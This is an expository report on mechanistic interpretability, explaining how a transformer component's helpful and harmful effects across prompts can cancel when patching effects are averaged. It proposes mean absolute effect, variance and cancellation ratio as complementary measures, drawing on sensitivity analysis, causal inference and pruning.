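# Opposite effects that cancel when component effects are averaged over prompts

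## Component effects and the average over prompts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. A common project is to find the parts of a language model responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly. Researchers usually alter one part at a time, measure how much the behaviour changes on each of a set of prompts, average those changes, and keep the parts with a large average change.

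A component can have large effects on individual prompts and still have an average effect near zero. Suppose an attention head, one of the small units inside a language model, raises the score of the right answer by 0.8 on 50 prompts and lowers it by 0.8 on 50 others. Its average effect is (50 × 0.8 − 50 × 0.8) / 100 = 0 because its positive and negative effects offset each other, which is called sign cancellation. A head that has no effect on any prompt also averages 0, so a researcher who looks only at averages will discard both.

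### Components and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, a bank of neurons that works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this computation as a running sum. Every head and every MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, which at any point is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token that could come next, which determine the tokens' probabilities.

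A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, or an edge (the connection that carries one component's output into a later one). The additive structure makes interventions easy to define, since a researcher can change one term of the sum while the rest of the computation runs as usual. It also means that some components can add to the logit of the right answer while others subtract from it.

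### The indirect object task

Much of the work on circuits uses a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The first clause names two people, the second repeats the giver's name, and the correct continuation is the other name, "Mary". They generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects.

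Their main metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. A positive value means the model prefers the correct name. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Stricter scoring gives lower figures. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had the model generate its most likely next token, which was correct on 92% of their IOI prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%, and uses the task partly because the model gets some prompts right and others wrong.

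The logit difference is a practical metric because it excludes effects that raise both names' logits equally, such as those of a component that only detects that some name should come next. It also captures small shifts that leave the top answer unchanged. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends it over the probability of the correct answer, which can miss components that hurt performance. Those components matter for sign cancellation, in which harmful effects offset helpful ones.

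### Ablation and activation patching

The crudest way to test a component is zero ablation, which sets its output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, so they used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across those prompts while keeping what is constant. Their reference prompts had the same templates but three unrelated names, so the average kept the sentence's grammar but lost the information about which name occurs twice.

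Activation patching replaces the component's output with its value on a single other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for it, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer it to zero and mean ablation, following an argument that these methods push the model into internal states far from any that real inputs produce.

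Patching needs a pair of prompts. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt differs from it in a key detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, pairs the clean prompt above with the same sentence ending in "Mary gave the bag to", for which the right answer is John. One patch of one head then goes as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the head's output.
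2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference, Mary minus John. Say it is 3.0.
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the stored one, and let all later layers compute from the altered residual stream. Say the logit difference is now 2.2.

The patch lowered the logit difference in favor of Mary, the right answer, by 0.8, so the head contributed 0.8 to that difference on this pair. If the patch had instead raised the logit difference to 3.5, the head's contribution would have been −0.5.

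Patching measures only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. The prompts are identical up to the giver's name in the second clause, so every activation before that name is the same in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. Patching a head that only detects that the text is English also changes nothing. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects what is measured. Swapping the giver reverses the correct answer, while using three unrelated names leaves the sentence with no single correct answer. Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, replacing a name and adding random noise to its vector, and found that they identified different sets of heads.

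### The per-prompt effect and its sign

Write m for the metric on the unmodified clean run of prompt pair i, and m′ for the metric after patching component c. The per-prompt effect is

eᵢ(c) = m − m′

A positive effect means the metric fell when the component lost its normal output, so the component helps on that prompt. A negative effect means the model does better without it.

Some researchers measure a loss, for which lower is better, so they have to reverse the order of subtraction for a positive effect to still mean that the component helps. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability and define the effect as the patched value minus the clean one. If patching a component halves the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.39 and the effect is +0.69.

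Patching can also go in the opposite direction. Zhang and Nanda insert clean activations into the corrupted run and measure how much of the correct behaviour returns, so their effect is the patched value minus the corrupted one. They divide this by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 1 means complete recovery. The two directions can give different results for the same component. Nanda points out that if either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, while restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

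### The mean effect

One prompt pair says little about a task, because any pair brings its own accidents. In Nanda's example John is a more common word than Mary, and a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises John's logit by about 1 relative to Mary's, when the whole logit difference is only about 3. If a researcher also runs the pair in reverse, with John as the right answer, the bias counts once against the correct name and once for it, and it disappears from the average. Averaging is the standard cure for this sort of noise, and a good one. For N prompt pairs the mean effect of a component is

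ē(c) = (e₁(c) + e₂(c) + … + e_N(c)) / N

Kramár and colleagues define the same quantity as an expected value over a distribution of prompt pairs, then take the absolute value of that average as the component's contribution. Zhang and Nanda averaged their IOI experiments over 500 prompts. More recently, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) computes an indirect effect for each attention head on each corrupted prompt, then averages over the prompts and over all of its datasets. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for people outside the field, notes that researchers sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs instead of relying on a single patch.

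Averaging over prompts removes the bias towards John, but it also removes any other quantity that changes sign from prompt to prompt, including a component's real effect. Consistently harmful effects, however, remain after averaging. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, which they named negative name movers, that lower the logit of the name they attend to. Patching the direct path from either head to the output greatly raised the average logit difference, so both heads were easy to identify as strongly negative. A head that helped on half of the prompts and hurt equally on the rest would have shown no average effect in the same experiment.

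### Attribution patching

Exact patching is expensive because every component needs its own run of the model on every prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from DeepMind, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. It treats the metric as a linear function of each activation near its clean value, so that the effect of a patch is the size of the change times the slope:

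eᵢ(c) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the component's activation, usually a vector, and the gradient ∂m/∂a, taken on the clean run, is the rate at which the metric changes with each entry of a. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for every component in the model, so only the dot products remain to be computed. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

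The estimate is only as accurate as the linear approximation behind it. Nanda found that it worked decently for the outputs of single heads but badly for large changes, such as replacing the whole residual stream. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between the estimated and exact effects of edges in a small model that completes Python documentation. Their method still recovered known circuits better overall than the slower alternatives. A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. A version of it performed best on average in the comparison by Mueller and colleagues.

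Kramár and colleagues traced some of the missed components to attention weights that barely respond to small changes, so the local slope is close to zero even though the full patch has a large effect. Other missed components had a direct effect on the output and an opposite effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating either could bring the estimated total to zero. These opposite effects also cancel, but they do so within one prompt pair, without any averaging over prompts.

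### From scores to circuits

Circuit researchers treat the model as a graph, with components such as heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges proposed as the part of the model that carries out a task. Wang and colleagues found the 26 attention heads in their IOI circuit by working backwards from the output and measuring at each step how patching changed the average logit difference. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour.

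Conmy and colleagues describe a general workflow in which researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, then patch repeatedly and remove whatever seems unnecessary. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step. It starts with the full graph and tries deleting each edge in turn. After each deletion, it measures how far the remaining graph's predictions differ from the full model's on every prompt and averages the results. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is never negative. If the deletion raises the average divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. For a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

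Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that most newer methods work in two steps. They first score every edge, usually by attribution patching, and then select edges up to a fixed limit. The simplest selection takes the highest-scoring edges. A greedy version starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-ranked edges that feed the components already chosen. Researchers who want the parts that improve performance rank edges by signed score, and those who want everything with a strong influence rank them by absolute score. An edge with a mean effect of zero ranks below every helpful edge by signed score and last by absolute score.

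Scores close to zero are also unstable. Nikankin and colleagues scored the edges on ten different samples of prompts and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI, and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on a multiple-choice task, had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. They suspected that these sign changes were noise and filtered the edges out. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), an overview of the competition for which they built the method, lists filters of this kind among the most effective techniques. But a mean can change sign between samples either because all of the edge's effects are tiny or because large effects in opposite directions nearly cancel, and the filter cannot distinguish these cases. In Nikankin and colleagues' validation runs on IOI, filtering alone reduced the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's from 0.056 to 0.035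 in Gemma-2, but increased it from 0.041 to 0.097 in GPT-2.

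## How an active component can have an average effect of zero

When a component's mean effect is near zero, other summaries of the same per-prompt effects are enough to tell whether it is inactive or has large effects that cancel. Computing them does not require running the model again.

### Measures of size, spread and cancellation

Take a component with effects e₁, …, e_N on N prompts and a mean effect ē. The mean absolute effect drops the signs before averaging:

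A = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_N|) / N

The standard deviation s measures how widely the effects spread around their mean. Its square is the variance:

s² = ((e₁ − ē)² + (e₂ − ē)² + … + (e_N − ē)²) / N

Kramár and colleagues define the cancellation ratio, which compares the size of the sum with the sum of the sizes:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N| / (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_N|) = 1 − |ē| / A

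The ratio is 0 when all effects share a sign and 1 when they cancel completely. It equals twice the smaller side's share of the total absolute effect, so if harmful effects make up a quarter of that total, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio is undefined for a component with no effect on any prompt, because the denominator is zero.

The mean square effect is another measure of size, since squaring also removes the signs. It has a simple relation to the mean. Write each effect as the mean plus a deviation, eᵢ = ē + dᵢ, so that eᵢ² = ē² + 2ēdᵢ + dᵢ². Averaging over the prompts removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. What remains is

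mean of eᵢ² = ē² + s²

The mean square effect is the square of the mean effect plus the variance, so a researcher who keeps only the mean discards the variance. If the mean is zero, the mean square effect equals the variance. A component with large effects can therefore have a mean of zero only if its effects vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

### Four heads on 100 prompts

The table gives invented effects for four attention heads on the same 100 prompts.

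| Head | Per-prompt effects | Mean | Mean absolute | Standard deviation | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.8 on 50 prompts, −0.7 on 50 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Q | +0.1 on all 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| R | +0.02 on 50, −0.02 on 50 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| S | +2.0 on 5, 0 on the other 95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0 |

Head P has an effect of 0.8 on 50 prompts and −0.7 on the other 50. Its mean effect is (50 × 0.8 − 50 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.05, and its mean absolute effect is (40 + 35) / 100 = 0.75, so the ratio is 1 − 0.05 / 0.75 = 0.93. Its mean square effect is (0.64 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.565, which equals 0.05² + 0.75².

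Each statistic puts the heads in a different order:

| Ranked by | Highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Mean | Q and S tied, P, R |
| Mean absolute effect | P, Q and S tied, R |
| Standard deviation | P, S, R, Q |
| Cancellation ratio | R, P, Q and S tied |

A researcher who keeps the two heads with the highest mean effects keeps Q and S. This discards P, even though P moves the logit difference by at least 0.7 on every prompt, which is at least seven times Q's largest effect.

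The cancellation ratio has the opposite fault, because it ranks R first even though R never changes the logit difference by more than 0.02. The ratio has no units and doesn't reflect the size of the effects, so it is only useful alongside a magnitude such as the mean absolute effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore group components by total absolute effect and report the ratio for each group.

Head S has a low mean for a different reason. Its very large effect on five prompts is diluted by the rest, where it has no effect. All its effects are positive, so nothing cancels, and averaging their absolute values still gives 0.10, the same as for Q. The standard deviation separates S from Q, but it would be a poor measure of importance by itself, because Q, which helps on every prompt, has a lower standard deviation than the negligible R. To find S, a researcher has to look at the largest effects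 or at the five prompts alone, where its mean is 2.0.

### How high a ratio arises by chance

Head P's ratio of 0.93 looks extreme, but effects that merely scatter around zero produce ratios about as high. Suppose a component's effects on n prompts are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The expected ratio follows in three steps:

1. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of the effects has a standard deviation of σ√n.
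2. A normal variable with mean 0 has an average absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The absolute value of the sum therefore averages 0.80σ√n, while the sum of the n absolute effects averages 0.80σn.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/√n, so the cancellation ratio is about 1 − 1/√n.

That comes to 0.80 for 25 prompts, 0.90 for 100, 0.99 for 10,000, and 0.91 for the 120 IOI prompt pairs on which Kramár and colleagues measured cancellation. Individual components vary around these values, and with 100 prompts about 95% would have a ratio above 0.75. The distribution need not be normal. If every effect has the same size and a random sign, the expected ratio for 100 prompts is 0.92, almost exactly P's. σ drops out of the calculation, so the baseline is the same for effects of 0.001 as for effects of 1.

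Repeating a patch gives the same result, apart from rounding, so measurement error does not explain why P helps on 50 of these prompts and hurts on the other 50. But the ratio doesn't indicate whether the signs depend on some property of the prompts, such as the order of the names, or vary with incidental details of wording. Finding out requires comparing the signs with the prompts and, preferably, predicting the signs on new ones. A low ratio on many prompts is more informative, because it means the component's effect has a fairly dependable direction. For example, when effects are normally distributed with a mean equal to their standard deviation, the ratio is only about 0.14 on a large sample.

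### Cancellation within a prompt and between components

This report covers cancellation across prompts. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel across token positions, between a component's direct and indirect effects on one prompt, and between different components. Taking the absolute value of each prompt's effect before averaging does not undo these other three kinds of cancellation.

**Token positions.** The same edge exists at every position in a prompt, and automatic methods commonly add its scores over positions. To test how much this matters, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task in two ways. One ranking took the absolute value of the score at every position before adding. The other added the signed scores within each prompt and then took the absolute value. Both added absolute values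 over prompts, so only cancellation between positions could make them differ. Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied a single method to different subsets of the data. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also define their circuits without reference to position, so they make no claim about whether parts of the model specialise by position.

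A component's direct and indirect effects can offset each other. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder threatens the hiker's life but also causes the ducking that saves it, and without the boulder the hiker would have lived anyway. Kramár and colleagues looked for this pattern in a network by dividing a component's direct effect by its total effect. Among three of the components that attribution patching had missed most badly, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so later layers must have offset most of what they did. In such cases the total effect is small on each prompt, so no way of averaging over prompts can reveal the offsetting effects. The researcher has to patch the direct and indirect routes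 separately.

Two components can consistently push the output in opposite directions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies four language models judging whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The paper also examines 81 later neurons and similar small units that the core can influence. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", whose contribution moves in the opposite direction to the core's, and 16 reinforced the core. One counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B contributed −5.7 to the verdict in the unmodified model. Weakening and then reversing the core's signal raised that contribution to +8.7.

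A counterweight like this opposes the verdict on both true and false statements, so its mean effect is clearly negative and easy to find. A researcher may instead underrate the core, because ablating it also removes the counterweights' opposition to it. The verdict then changes less than it would if the counterweights stayed as they were.

### The precedent in sensitivity analysis

Scientists who work with large computer simulations had to deal with cancelling effects long before circuit research existed. A simulation of atmospheric chemistry, for example, can have a great many inputs, and sensitivity analysis is the study of which inputs matter to the output. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed an inexpensive way to screen them:

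1. Choose a random setting of all k inputs and run the simulation.
2. Change one input by a fixed step Δ and run it again. The change in the output divided by Δ is that input's elementary effect at this setting.
3. Change the next input, starting from the new setting, and continue until every input has changed once. This takes k + 1 runs.
4. Repeat from other random settings, then compute the mean and standard deviation of each input's elementary effects.

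An input here corresponds to a component, and a setting of the other inputs corresponds to a prompt. The elementary effects keep their signs, so an input that raises the output in some settings and lowers it in others can have a mean effect near zero.

According to *Designs for Estimating Elementary Effects of Simulator Experiments* (2013), Morris called an input non-influential only if the mean and standard deviation of its effects were both small. A large standard deviation, whatever the mean, indicated that the input had a nonlinear effect or interacted with other inputs. Head P is active by this rule, but ranking inputs by the mean alone would make it seem inactive.

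Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, warned that the mean could miss an influential input in this way. For example, one of their benchmark functions contains factors built from |4x − 2|, where x runs from 0 to 1. This expression falls with a slope of −4 until x reaches 0.5 and then rises with a slope of +4. The average slope over the whole range is 0, but the average size of the slope is 4.

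They proposed averaging the absolute values of the elementary effects. Reading the mean and standard deviation together would also have revealed the problem, but they considered that inefficient for models with many inputs and outputs, and wanted one number that could rank the inputs reliably. They also considered squared effects but preferred absolute values because a few extreme effects distort their average less. Among the four heads, squaring would move S clearly ahead of Q, with mean squares of 0.20 and 0.01, because it gives more weight to S's five large effects. Whether that is a distortion depends on whether the researcher wants to find components that act rarely but strongly.

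The absolute value discards the direction of the effect, which Campolongo and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. They therefore report the signed mean too, since it needs no additional runs. If both means are high, the input changes the output in a consistent direction, but if only the absolute mean is high, the direction depends on the other inputs. Reporting both is now ordinary practice in the field. The *Procedure* for Morris's method in the documentation for the mogp-emulator software package lists both means and warns that the signed one can mislead because opposite effects cancel.

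### No average effect and no effect on anyone

Medical statisticians distinguish a treatment with no average effect from one that affects nobody. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) explains the difference with an imaginary family of 20 Greek gods who may receive heart transplants. Ten of them would die if all received a transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect on deaths is zero. But the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live, save six who would otherwise die, and make no difference to the other eight. If each death caused counts as +1 and each death prevented as −1, the mean absolute effect is 12 / 20 = 0.6 and the cancellation ratio is 1.

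*A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) traces the two hypotheses to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher. Let Yᵢ(1) be person i's outcome with treatment and Yᵢ(0) their outcome without it.

- Neyman's null hypothesis is that the average of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) is zero.
- Fisher's sharp null hypothesis is that Yᵢ(1) = Yᵢ(0) for every person.

The sharp null hypothesis (the effect is zero on every prompt) implies Neyman's null hypothesis (the average effect is zero), but the reverse does not hold. A mean effect of zero for an attention head therefore supports only Neyman's null. It does not show that the head plays no part in a task, because that claim requires the sharp null.

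This gap is hard to close in a clinical trial because each patient either receives the treatment or does not, so one of the two outcomes always remains unknown. Ding notes that the data therefore cannot determine the variance of the individual effects. In the family of gods that variance is 0.6, but the death rate in a trial would be the same in both groups, which would not reveal the variance. Testing the sharp null may not help either. In one of Ding's simulations of 100 people, the treatment had individual effects, but Fisher's test, applied to the difference between the group averages, detected them in only 8 of 1,000 random assignments.

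A researcher can run a language model on the same prompt with and without the patch, so the per-prompt effect is the individual causal effect that a trial can never observe. Mueller describes neural networks as complete causal graphs, which fully account for how an input becomes an output. Ahmad and colleagues likewise treat the forward pass as a deterministic causal model in which only the prompt comes from outside. One prompt with an effect clearly larger than rounding error refutes the sharp null for that patch, without any statistical test. Exact patching computes these individual effects before averaging them, so reporting only the mean throws away information that the researcher already has.

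Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more cautious about claims about single prompts. They distinguish the average result of an intervention over a set of prompts from the counterfactual question of what the model would have done on one prompt under an intervention that nobody observed. They consider most answers to the counterfactual question unverifiable without controlled supervision. This objection hardly applies to a patch that the researcher has actually run, because the output can be read directly. It matters more when someone generalises from that output, since, as they say of their own example, a result for one forward pass does not carry over to other inputs without a model of the structure behind it. Likewise, an effect of +0.8 has been shown only for the prompt, corrupted partner and metric used to measure it.

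### The causal faithfulness assumption

Researchers in causal discovery use statistical data to infer which variables cause which. Many of their methods assume causal faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of a circuit. Under this assumption, causally connected variables are also statistically dependent, so if two variables are independent, no open causal path joins them.

Cancellation can make the faithfulness assumption false. Hernán and Robins give the example of a transplant that raises the risk of death in women and lowers it by the same amount in men, in a population with equal numbers of each. Transplant and death are then statistically independent, although the transplant changes everyone's risk. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) mentions biochemical pathways in which one route compensates for another, and *Causal Discovery Grounding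 and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) calls the cancellation of paths a long-standing obstacle for the field. Compensating pathways resemble a component whose direct and indirect effects offset each other. The transplant example is closer to cancellation over prompts, because women and men correspond to two groups of prompts on which a component has opposite effects.

A mean effect of zero does not by itself violate causal faithfulness, however, because it is a weaker condition than independence. Independence requires the whole distribution of the outcome to be the same with and without the intervention, while a zero mean effect requires only the same average. Suppose a researcher flips a coin for each prompt to decide whether to patch a head that helps by 0.8 on half of the prompts and hurts by 0.8 on the other half. Two cases show the difference:

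- The unmodified logit difference is 3.0 on every prompt. Patching changes it to 2.2 on half of them and 3.8 on the rest. The average is still 3.0, but a value of 2.2 can only come from a patched run, so the patch and the metric are dependent.
- The unmodified logit difference is 3.0 where the head helps and 2.2 where it hurts. Patching lowers 3.0 to 2.2 and raises 2.2 to 3.0. Half of the values are 3.0 and half are 2.2 with or without the patch, so the two are independent even though the head affects every prompt.

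Only the second case violates causal faithfulness. With a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the average determines the whole distribution, so a zero average effect in a randomised trial always means independence, as in the transplant example. A logit difference can take any value, so exact independence would require a coincidence like the one in the second case. Comparing the full distributions would therefore still reveal most heads whose large effects average to zero, and comparing each prompt's output with and without the intervention would reveal all of them.

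Hernán and Robins assume causal faithfulness in most of their book because perfect cancellation is rare. That rarity is less reassuring for circuits, for two reasons. First, a component is discarded if its mean effect is below the cutoff, even if the mean isn't exactly zero, as with head P's mean of 0.05. Second, the design of a study can make cancellation exact. Hernán and Robins give the example of studies that match treated and untreated people on some characteristic, which forces two associations to offset each other. Balanced prompt sets can do something similar. They remove GPT-2 small's bias towards John from the average, and in the same way they cancel the direct effects, under zero ablation, of any head that always raises John's logit by the same amount.

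## Why the same component helps on some prompts and hurts on others

A component's effects can cancel when averaged over a balanced prompt set only if they already differ in sign from prompt to prompt. Training is one reason they differ. In the ideal case, it stops only when each component's help on some examples offsets its harm on others.

### Training balances help against harm

Training adjusts a language model's weights to lower its loss, the negative log-probability of each token, averaged over a large body of text. If training fully converges, it reaches a stationary point, where the slope of the average loss with respect to every weight is zero.

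Now multiply the output of one attention head by a number α. Setting α = 1 gives the normal model and α = 0 zero-ablates the head. Let ℓᵢ(α) be the loss on training example i, and let gᵢ be its slope at α = 1. If gᵢ is negative, turning the head up slightly would lower the loss, so the head helps on that example. If gᵢ is positive, the head hurts. The average of these slopes follows in four steps:

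1. The last thing a head does is multiply an internal vector by its output matrix W. Multiplying the head's output by α therefore has the same effect as multiplying every entry of W by α.
2. By the chain rule, the slope of the average loss L with respect to α, at α = 1, is dL/dα = Σ W_jk · ∂L/∂W_jk, summed over all entries of W.
3. At a stationary point every ∂L/∂W_jk is zero, so dL/dα = 0.
4. L is the average of the ℓᵢ, so dL/dα is the average of the gᵢ, and (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N = 0.

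No single gᵢ has to be zero. If the average gᵢ were negative, slightly larger output weights would lower the loss, so further training would increase those weights.

The argument works for any component whose output can be scaled by changing its output weights, including neurons and MLP blocks. It doesn't generally work for an edge, because scaling an edge changes the input to only one later component, and usually no change to the weights does that. In models such as GPT-2, the argument extends to mean ablation because each layer adds a trained bias vector to its output, so the first-order effect of adding any constant vector also averages to zero. It doesn't cover patching in an activation from a paired prompt, which is neither a scaling nor a constant shift.

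Engineers who prune neural networks, removing parts to make them faster, have known about this for a long time. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, worked with image networks and removed feature maps, the grids of activations that a network's filters produce. For a feature map with activation h and a cost C, their first-order estimate of its effect is

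y = h · ∂C/∂h

This quantity, y, is the slope gᵢ for a feature map. They note that its expected value goes to zero after enough training, which is why an older method, Optimal Brain Damage, ignores it and uses curvature. But y still varies from example to example, so they average |y|. If y is normally distributed around 0, this average is about 0.80 times the standard deviation of y, as in the earlier calculation of chance ratios. They describe the average as proportional to the variance of y, but by their formula it is proportional to the standard deviation.

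Singh, Kadi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stability Based Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep CNNs* that a single weight can have an average gradient of zero and still affect the loss on individual examples. *Task-Aware Hybrid QUBO Optimization for Structured Neural Network Pruning* (2026) cites possible cancellation between inputs as a reason to add squared gradients to a pruning score.

### Why ablation still has a cost on average

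An average slope of zero doesn't mean that removing a head is free. Ablation takes α all the way from 1 to 0, and over that distance the curvature of the loss matters. Write hᵢ for the curvature on example i. To second order, the effect of the head is

eᵢ = ℓᵢ(0) − ℓᵢ(1) ≈ −gᵢ + hᵢ/2

The slopes average to zero but the curvatures do not, and at a minimum of the loss their average cannot be negative. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, estimate the average curvature by the average of gᵢ², which is exact if the model's predicted probabilities match the data. The average cost of removing a component is then

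(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²) / 2N

The average increase in loss from ablation therefore depends on the squares of the slopes, which don't cancel as the slopes themselves do in the first-order average. *Group Fisher Pruning for Practical Network Compression* (2021) uses the same relation, treating the slope and curvature of the average loss as the mean and variance of the per-example slopes.

This gives a rough estimate of how much cancellation to expect on the training data. If the slopes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the curvature is the same on every example, the mean effect of ablation is about σ²/2. With σ = 0.1, the mean effect is 0.005 and the mean absolute effect is 0.08, for a cancellation ratio of 0.94. With σ = 0.5, the mean effect is 0.125 and the mean absolute effect is 0.41, for a ratio of 0.70. A component's effects should therefore cancel almost completely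 when they are small and only partly when they are larger.

The estimate becomes less reliable as effects grow, because the expansion holds only for small changes. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) notes that pruning often makes large changes. When Molchanov and colleagues removed single feature maps from a network trained to recognise birds, a few removals raised the average training loss a lot, many barely changed it, and some lowered it slightly. A second-order term that can only raise the loss does not explain those decreases.

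### Where the balance fails

The zero average depends on several conditions that fail in practice, including that training minimises only the loss. Developers often add weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, training stops where ∂L/∂W_jk = −λW_jk, and the average slope becomes −λ times the sum of the squared entries of W. This is negative, so the head helps slightly on average even to first order.

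Training may also end before it converges, which is Singh and colleagues' objection to the argument of Molchanov and colleagues. People often stop training early, when the error on separate validation data stops improving, and the average gradient on the training data is then not guaranteed to be zero.

The balance holds only for the training loss over the whole training distribution, which is its most important limit for circuit research. Circuit studies usually use a narrow set of prompts and a different metric, such as the logit difference. A head can help on every IOI prompt and still satisfy the balance if it does enough harm on other prompts.

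*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a group of heads that hurt a model's performance on IOI prompts, on average, while the model as a whole was improving. The paper studied training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the 160-million-parameter model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68. During the same period, its accuracy in choosing between the two names on IOI prompts dropped to 31.7%, well below chance, before rising to nearly 100% later in training. At the low point, Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 of the model's 144 heads as harmful and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. This raised the mean logit difference on new prompts by 0.80.

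The sign of an effect can also change during training. At the low point, replacing the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name raised the mean logit difference by 0.95, but in the fully trained model the same replacement lowered it by 4.12.

### A fixed push towards one answer

Some components favour a particular answer regardless of the question. Suppose a head always adds 0.5 to the logit of option A in a set of two-option questions. It helps when A is correct and hurts when B is correct. If each option is correct on half of the prompts, the head's mean effect under zero ablation is zero. If A is correct on 70% of them, the mean is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. The mean changes because the mix of correct answers in the dataset changes, while the head does the same thing on every prompt.

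The result also depends on how the researcher orients the metric. They can orient it by correctness, subtracting the wrong option's logit from the correct one's, or by a fixed token, always subtracting B's logit from A's. The table compares the head above with one that adds 0.5 to the correct option's logit.

| Head | Metric | Effect when A is correct | Effect when B is correct | Mean on a balanced set |
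|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always raises A | Correct minus wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Always raises A | A minus B | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raises the correct option | Correct minus wrong | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raises the correct option | A minus B | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Each metric detects a different head and misses the other. Orienting the metric by correctness suits a study of how the model finds the answer, and using the fixed token suits a study of why it favours A. The mean absolute effect is 0.5 in every row, so selecting heads by it would keep both under either metric but wouldn't distinguish them.

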